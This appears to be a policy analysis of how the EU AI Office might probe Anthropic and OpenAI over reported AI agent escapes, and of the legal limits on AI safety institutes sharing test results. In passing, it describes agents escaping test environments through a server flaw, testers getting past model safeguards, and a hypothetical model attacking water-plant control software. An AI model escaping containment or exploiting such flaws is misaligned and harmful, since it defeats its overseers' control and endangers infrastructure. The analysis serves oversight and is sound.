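Several reports in October, including Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), said that the EU was already investigating the two companies. This was true in the ordinary sense that officials were asking questions, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

The Commission now plans to open formal probes into Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to begin that month but said it might wait until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and the plan could still change during that assessment.

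Formal proceedings can lead to a fine, but to get a model to test, the AI Office would still need the Commission to adopt an access decision.

### No known access decision

A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", which is the best evidence that it has not adopted an access decision. The spokesperson was talking about OpenAI and Anthropic, so the statement does not rule out a decision addressed to Google, Meta or a Chinese developer. Such a decision could also be confidential.

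Other evidence supports this. The AI Board, which the office must consult before an evaluation, met on 18 November. Uuk's account of it mentions a review of recent technology, AI literacy and national test schemes, but no planned evaluation. The Board next meets in early March 2027, although the office could perhaps consult it in writing before then. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories would have had less reason to write it if they had known of an evaluation.

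The Commission may simply have followed the Act's order for compliance checks, which allows it to evaluate a model only after the company's information proves insufficient. It received the detailed replies in late November, so it could hardly have judged them before December. This explanation is incomplete, because the office can investigate a systemic risk without first asking for documents. The hacking incidents would have been a strong reason to do so as early as August.

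The office may not have been ready to test a model then. It added 38 staff over the summer, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became its lead scientific adviser. The office can also consult the scientific panel's 60 independent experts, whom Virkkunen convened on 9 October to discuss the incidents. But new staff need time to set up secure computers and plan their tests, and a failed first evaluation would help the companies' lawyers.

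Politics probably matters too. Bloomberg expects formal investigations to increase tension with the United States, and an order to hand over an American company's model weights would increase it more. A request for documents is a politically easier first step for both sides.

### What the office cannot learn from documents

The AI Office can learn from the companies' replies when staff noticed an escape, how the test environment was connected to the internet and whether anyone had warned of the danger. A tester with access to the model but no documents would learn none of this. The letters were a sensible choice for deciding whether a company was negligent.

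They are less useful for predicting what a model will do next. Suppose OpenAI writes that it has repaired the flaw in its package server and retrained the model to stay within its limits. Officials can check the repair from technical records. To find out whether the retraining worked, someone has to put the model in a sealed environment with a different flaw and see whether the model exploits it. OpenAI may have done this and sent the results, but the office would have to trust that the company chose a hard enough test.

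The question about monitoring has the same problem. A company can explain how it reads its model's chain of thought for signs of trouble, but an evaluator with access to the raw text could compare what the model writes with what it does and judge whether the monitoring would catch a harmful plan.

Virkkunen told the reporters in Lisbon that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This is a more basic limit, because a company can be fined for giving a false answer but can't report an incident it has not noticed. Outside investigators with access to the service logs could search for incidents the company had missed, and with access to the model they could try to provoke new ones.

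The Commission therefore has good reasons to request access to the models themselves if the replies leave these questions open. The access power may have been useful even though the Commission has not yet used it, since developers may have answered the letters promptly because they knew that the office could demand more. But they would also have had reason to answer if the office had only a right to documents, because the maximum fine for ignoring its questions is the same as for refusing access to a model. The replies are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would respond to an order to hand over its weights.

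## What institutes can share with one another

The UK and US institutes tested two unreleased models together in 2024, and members of the International Network ran three exercises in 2024 and 2025. In these projects, the institutes mostly shared test methods and scores. Sharing confidential findings is harder because EU law, developers' contracts and secrecy rules limit what officials may tell colleagues abroad.

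### The American and British joint tests

The two institutes agreed to work together on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they planned to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also share information across all their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so a developer can use its contract with one institute to keep results from the other. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which states intentions and normally creates no legal duties.

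By December the institutes had gone further than planned and tested two closed models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The developers gave both institutes access, so neither had to hand a model to the other.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes separate but complementary tests by an American and a British team, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Both teams got around the safeguards most of the time. The model solved 13 of the American team's 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. The British team used 47 challenges, including 32 of its own, and found the new model slightly ahead on those at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice (36% against 29%). The British team did not publish its biology results.

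The hacking results for o1 differed more. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that it solved 45% of the American challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the British challenges, it matched the best comparison model at apprentice level (46% each) and did worse on easier tasks (79% against 90%). The early version they tested had trouble using software tools, so the scores may partly reflect how well each team worked around this.

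A foreign government would have thought o1 a clear advance in hacking if it had seen only the American score, but not if it had seen only the British scores. A score is therefore of limited use abroad unless the recipient also knows how the testers obtained it. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also warn in their technical report on Claude that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate to release.

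Both institutes tested during the same short period before launch. If American officials insist on testing first, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026, the teams can no longer compare findings while both still have time to change their tests.

### Three exercises by the International Network

In October and November 2024, teams from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They used three public sets of questions, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages. Singapore AISI explains that the teams knew the mathematics and reading questions were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. They used them anyway to learn how to run a test together. The teams met every week and recorded the choices they made.

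According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led an exercise in February 2025 to test whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The teams tested two models with published weights in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that the safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. They also found that an AI model used to grade the answers did not always agree with human reviewers, which matters for any institute that relies on automatic grading.

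In July 2025 the same nine members published a joint testing exercise on AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). This time the teams tested both open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks, mainly to study how to carry out such tests. The US remained a member of the network but does not appear in the published participant lists for either 2025 exercise.

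The exercises therefore relied mainly on openly released models. The July exercise also used closed models, but nothing published suggests that developers gave the teams special access to them. Any paying customer could probably have used those models for the same tasks.

Any institute can download published weights without permission, so a team in Nairobi can run exactly the same model as a team in London. For a closed model, each institute needs its own account, and its own agreement with the developer if it wants a version without safeguards. The UK institute probably could not lend its access to Kenya's team, because a developer would almost certainly limit access to the people named in its agreement. The network has shown that nine or ten governments can agree on how to run a test, but it has not yet tried to share a closed model that customers cannot use.

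### The network since its change of name

The network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that its mandate now puts more emphasis on the science of testing. The UK became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. In 2026 the network published a document on best practice in evaluations, which the AI Security Institute presents as part of its work on a shared understanding of how AI systems behave.

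Test methods are a sensible subject for a group whose members cannot easily exchange secrets. The narrower mandate may also make it easier for the US to stay in the group, because agreeing on how to measure a risk does not commit members to regulating it.

The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China, India, Brazil, Israel and Chile are not members. Neither are Germany and Italy, although both signed the 2024 Seoul statement that led to the network. The US announced Kenya as the final founding member instead (CSIS, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024). Germany and Italy can still learn about the network's work through the EU's AI Office.

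China's absence is a bigger gap. Members can download and test many Chinese models, but the network gives them no way to warn Chinese officials about a dangerous one or to learn of flaws that Chinese testers find.

### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, limits what the AI Office can disclose. The Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, source code, classified information, security interests and the effectiveness of investigations (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*). Officials must also delete data once they no longer need it, so the records of an old test may no longer exist when a foreign institute asks for them.

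Paragraph 5 contains the rule on sharing confidential information outside the EU. The Commission may do so if three conditions are met:

- the exchange is necessary and complies with the relevant international and trade agreements
- the recipient is one of the "regulatory authorities of third countries", which means countries outside the EU
- the EU has a confidentiality arrangement with that authority that guarantees adequate protection

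Even then, the Commission may share the information but does not have to.

Paragraph 4 states that the confidentiality rules do not affect the Commission's rights and duties on "the exchange of information and the dissemination of warnings", including in cross-border cooperation. This preserves rights that exist elsewhere in the law but does not clearly create new ones, so it may not permit the Commission to warn any government it chooses about a dangerous model. If it let the Commission send secrets to any foreign authority, the conditions in paragraph 5 would be pointless. *Recital 167*, which explains the purpose of Article 78, also mentions cooperation only between authorities at EU and national level.

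Many useful warnings contain no secrets. For example, the AI Office could warn that attackers can use AI to break into a particular type of control software, and advise operators to disconnect it from the internet, without revealing anything about the model's design.

### Whether a testing institute is a regulatory authority

The AI Act does not define "regulatory authority". In ordinary language, the term means a body that makes or enforces rules, which excludes the UK institute and CAISI.

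The Commission could try reading Article 78 more broadly, since the article exists to protect information and a body's power to impose fines has little to do with how well it keeps secrets. The Commission might also make an arrangement with the institute's parent department. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which regulates AI companies, as its export controls on Anthropic showed. The UK institute belongs to a department whose ministers have regulatory powers over telecommunications. If the department counts as the authority, the institute's testers could arguably count as its staff.

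A developer could object that the information had gone to researchers who don't regulate anything, whatever their institute is called. That objection seems stronger, because lawmakers could easily have written "public authorities" if they had wanted to include research bodies. A cautious Commission lawyer would probably advise against sending trade secrets to either institute under paragraph 5.

The EU has had confidentiality arrangements for medicines with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 2003, and in 2017 the FDA agreed to share even trade secrets from its factory inspections. These arrangements are a useful model for confidentiality terms between institutes, but they do not help an institute that only tests, because the FDA is a regulator. The two steps were fourteen years apart, which suggests that full exchange takes a long time to negotiate.

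An institute could avoid the dispute over a developer's own secrets by getting the developer's consent. In competition cases, companies often sign waivers that let the Commission discuss their confidential information with foreign authorities. An AI developer could sign a similar waiver for a test result, though it could not waive the protection of classified information or another company's secrets.

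### Limits on the British and American institutes

The UK has no equivalent of Article 78 governing what its institute may share. The main constraints on the institute are its agreements with developers, whose terms are mostly unpublished, and the general law on confidential information. Under that law, someone who receives confidential information for one purpose usually may not use it for another. If a developer supplied a model so that the institute could help improve its safeguards, sending details of the model to a foreign regulator might well be a breach of confidence.

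The Official Secrets Act 1989 also makes it a crime for a British official to disclose without authority information about security, or confidential information from another country, if the disclosure is damaging. Ministers can authorise a disclosure, but they would be reluctant to pass on American secrets without American consent.

Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The 2024 memorandum with the UK is not a statute, so it probably doesn't give CAISI's staff that authority. They would need the developer's permission or another legal basis. CAISI's mandate to guard against burdensome foreign rules makes officials less likely to look for a legal basis for sharing with the AI Office.

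Classification can restrict the explanation of a result even when the result is harmless. US AISI and UK AISI report that, for the o1 test, specialists from the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA read the records of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. An expert's remark that a technique matches one used by a foreign intelligence service could be classified even if the record of the attempt is not.

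Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. A 1958 agreement lets the US and the UK exchange information about weapon design. The EU's institutions have no equivalent agreement with the US, so the US might be able to lawfully share a finding that depended on such information with the UK but not with them.

Export controls also restrict the sharing of technical material, such as model weights and some attack code. The American rules on hacking tools exclude technology exchanged to disclose a software flaw or respond to a cyberattack, so institutes should still be able to send many warnings to the companies that need them. The exclusion does not clearly cover a general exchange of model weights between institutes.

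### A finding made in Brussels

Suppose the AI Office tests an American company's model that is already on sale in the EU. The office retrains the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the model then takes over a copy of a water-treatment plant's control software in 3 of 10 attempts. British and American plants use the same software. The office now has a description of the flaw the model exploited, the model's success rate, working attack code and some knowledge of how the company trained the model.

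It should first tell the software's manufacturer about the flaw. The manufacturer can send a fix to customers in every country, which would probably protect more British and American plants than any exchange between institutes. The EU's trade agreement with the UK also provides for their computer emergency teams to exchange information about vulnerabilities.

The success rate is information about the AI model, and the company might call it confidential business information because publishing it would hurt sales. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade-secrecy claims as a difficulty in enforcing the Act, although Article 78 protects genuine secrets. The office could reply that a dangerous ability its own testers discovered is not a secret the company had kept, especially if the company did not know about it. But the office might also want to keep the result confidential while it investigates.

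The attack code and the details of the model's training are harder to send. The office would need either the company's consent, which would cover only the company's own secrets, or a recipient that meets the conditions in paragraph 5. The Drinking Water Inspectorate, which supervises the cybersecurity of water companies in England, is clearly a regulator. If the EU had an arrangement with the inspectorate, the office could send it confidential information. But the inspectorate would need the UK institute's help to understand the model, so the arrangement would have to let it consult the institute.

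If the company had given the office the weights under an American export licence, the office would need further American permission to send them from Brussels to London. The UK institute would do better to ask the company for its own access. Once it knew which type of software to test, it could try to reproduce the result without seeing the office's records.

The American government could do the same, probably more easily, since the company is American and CAISI may already have an agreement with it. Some officials in Washington might treat the office's warning as the start of a trade dispute, but they could have their own testers check the result.

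Article 78 does not stop the developer from talking about its own model. The office could ask the developer to tell the institutes in London and Washington about the danger, and the developer might agree, to show that it was dealing with the problem. If it refused, the office could not be sure that the institutes knew, although it could still publish a general warning.

### A finding made in London

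Suppose the UK institute makes the same discovery three weeks before the model goes on sale. The developer has supplied a version without safeguards under a voluntary agreement, and the institute wants to tell the AI Office what it found.

The institute can share results with allied governments if the agreement allows it. If the agreement doesn't cover sharing, the institute would be wise to ask the developer first. The developer might let it share the success rate but not the attack method, or ask it to wait until the developer has improved the safeguards. If the test relied on secret information from an American agency, the institute would also need American consent.

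The AI Office probably could not order access before launch, but it could use the three weeks to consult the AI Board, plan a test and prepare an access decision. Without the warning, it might not start this work until the model was on sale. The warning would therefore be useful even if the institute sent no code or details of the model.

The developer might also fix the problem before launch without anyone telling the AI Office. Europeans would still benefit from the fix. But if it only worked against the attack the British team had tried, the AI Office would not know to look for variations.

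The British obstacle is easier to remove than the European one. The institute and a developer can add a clause on sharing to their agreement in a few days if both want to. Changing the recipients allowed by Article 78 would require amending the AI Act, which takes many months.

### Whether enforcement powers make partners share less

Some people worry that the AI Office receives less information from its partners because it can fine developers. A company that expects the office to use the British institute's test results as evidence might refuse the test, or make the institute promise not to share the results with the office. The institute would then have to choose between helping the office and keeping its access to the company's models.

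Developers have some reason to worry, because the European Commission can use other authorities' information to prove a breach, which can lead to a fine. But the Commission's implementing regulation protects an institute from having its work circulate widely. The accused company can see the file only after it has received preliminary findings, and the company and those acting for it may use the documents only in that case or related ones.

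A promise not to use a partner's findings as evidence would help only partly. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use certain information from the Commission as evidence, but could consider it when deciding whether to start their own case. Similarly, the AI Office could leave a British report out of the file, but its officials would still know what to look for in their own test.

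The public record gives only weak support to the worry that enforcement powers hinder cooperation. The UK and US institutes, which had no such powers, tested Claude and o1 together without the AI Office. But Australia, Canada, Kenya and other members without the AI Office's powers did not take part in those tests either. In 2024 the office had not yet built up its technical staff and could have contributed little. In the network's own exercises, it ran some of the cybersecurity tests alongside institutes that have no regulatory role.

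Thurnherr and colleagues also mention joint pre-release tests by the UK with Japan and with Singapore. They may mean the network's exercises, which used models that were already available. If the UK did run private pre-release tests with those countries, the AI Office's absence would look more significant, though its lack of technical staff could still explain it.

Other explanations fit the evidence at least as well. Some developers told CFG they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work. This is anecdotal, and the companies have an interest in flattering a tester, but it is plausible because engineers want findings they can use. The White House's request in September 2026 also shows that an institute can lose access even if it has no power to fine.

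A more basic problem with the argument about evidence is that the companies already had the results, because the two institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their findings before release. The AI Office can now demand such documents from a developer under Article 91 if it needs them to judge compliance. A British promise to keep findings confidential would therefore protect a developer much less than it might seem to, unless the results were classified or the institute delivered them only in conversation.

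Enforcement powers probably have more effect on the sharing of unfinished work. During the Llama exercise, specialists from three countries discussed their problems every week. A British researcher who suspects a flaw but has not confirmed it may hesitate to mention it in a meeting with AI Office staff, who might feel obliged to act. These early suspicions are often what another tester most needs to hear, and an information request cannot obtain them if nobody mentioned them.

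No institute has publicly said that it withheld a result from the AI Office because of the Office's powers. Some may have done so, but outsiders have no good way to measure how often this happens.

### How European enforcement could help other countries

Christoph argues the opposite, that European enforcement could produce information that regulators elsewhere can use. But he says paperwork would benefit nobody if it met a legal requirement without revealing anything useful about safety.

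The case that one country's legal powers can help other countries is strongest for documents that companies would not have written otherwise. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models, and publish a summary where this is necessary to deal with those risks. Anyone can read a published summary. A developer could also send the full report to the UK institute or the South Korean ministry, because Article 78 binds officials and does not stop a company from sharing its own documents. Once the report is written, another government can ask for a copy, which takes the company little extra work to provide.

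Institutes can also use one another's questions to companies, even when the answers are confidential. For example, the UK institute could ask OpenAI and Anthropic the AI Office's November questions about escaped agents without seeing the answers they gave the AI Office. The companies might decline, but they could hardly object to the amount of work, since they have already answered the same questions.

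The office's powers may therefore make it a better source of information for other countries, even if they make it a worse recipient. It can obtain a company's internal records of an incident, which an institute relying on voluntary cooperation might never see. To help other countries, it would have to publish what it learns with the secrets removed, or persuade the company to share the rest.

### Shared methods, agreements and joint tests

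Sharing test methods is the easiest way to cooperate. Two institutes that use the same method can compare their scores without exchanging confidential information about the model. The UK institute already publishes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, and the American team used it for its hacking tests of o1. CSIS, whose paper had funding from Microsoft, recommended in 2024 that the network develop a common approach to testing and avoid spreading its resources over too many projects.

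If institutes published every test task, developers could train their models on the answers. The institutes could instead publish the general method and exchange the tasks in confidence. Trade-secret law would cause fewer problems because the tasks would usually belong to an institute rather than a developer, although some tasks about weapons would still have to stay secret. Shared methods would also not help an institute that cannot get access to the model.

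A bilateral agreement could deal with confidential results. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a memorandum between the UK institute and the AI Office, clear rules on who tests which systems, and recognition of each other's results. They would keep some sensitive work separate, such as pre-release tests involving national security, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

A memorandum could settle who contacts whom when a test finds something serious and restrict the use of British results as evidence, but it could not override Article 78. The UK could solve part of that problem by creating the regulator that parliamentary committees have asked for, which would clearly be a regulatory authority. The regulator could receive confidential information from Brussels and consult the institute under strict conditions.

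Recognising each other's results would save work, but the AI Office could not demand better safeguards based on a British test alone, because Article 93 ties such a demand to an evaluation under Article 92. A British result could still help the office decide what to test and how, which might reduce weeks of work to days.

The Commission could also appoint people from the UK institute as independent experts for an evaluation. This would give the Commission experienced testers, but it would have to consider the institute's agreements with the company under evaluation. The experts would also have to keep what they learned confidential, so they could not share the results with the institute.

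Joint tests after release seem the most practical option for closed models. The AI Office could obtain access by law and the UK institute by agreement, and both could run the same test in the same week. With the developer's consent, they could compare the details as well as the scores. The tests would come too late to improve the safeguards before launch, but both governments would quickly learn whether a result depended on one team's methods.

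The EU could separate testing from enforcement to reduce developers' fear of fines. CFG suggested in 2024 that the AI Office concentrate on the rules and leave safety research to a new scientific institution. British researchers might share more with a separate body, but it would need its own staff and a way to get access to models. If it had to report every serious finding to the AI Office, developers might not trust it any more than they trust the office now.

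Other proposals are global. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes linking the network with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which could bring in countries that have no institute. She points to the UN's civil aviation agency, founded in 1944, as a case where governments replaced separate safety rules with a common system. Institutes could also learn from how aviation gathers evidence. International rules require accident investigators to look for ways to prevent future accidents rather than for someone to blame, which makes people more willing to talk to them.

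In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set rules for containing AI models with strong hacking skills and keep a registry of serious security incidents. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) adds that they want the registry to become public eventually. A few days earlier, Virkkunen had told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with AI systems that escape control. The Act may give the EU enough power to act against a company, but it does not require the Commission to warn, for example, a water company in Kenya. A registry could include the basic facts of an escape without exposing anyone's weights or source code, so it would avoid many of the legal problems that affect shared test results. It would still depend on companies noticing incidents and on governments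 requiring them to report.
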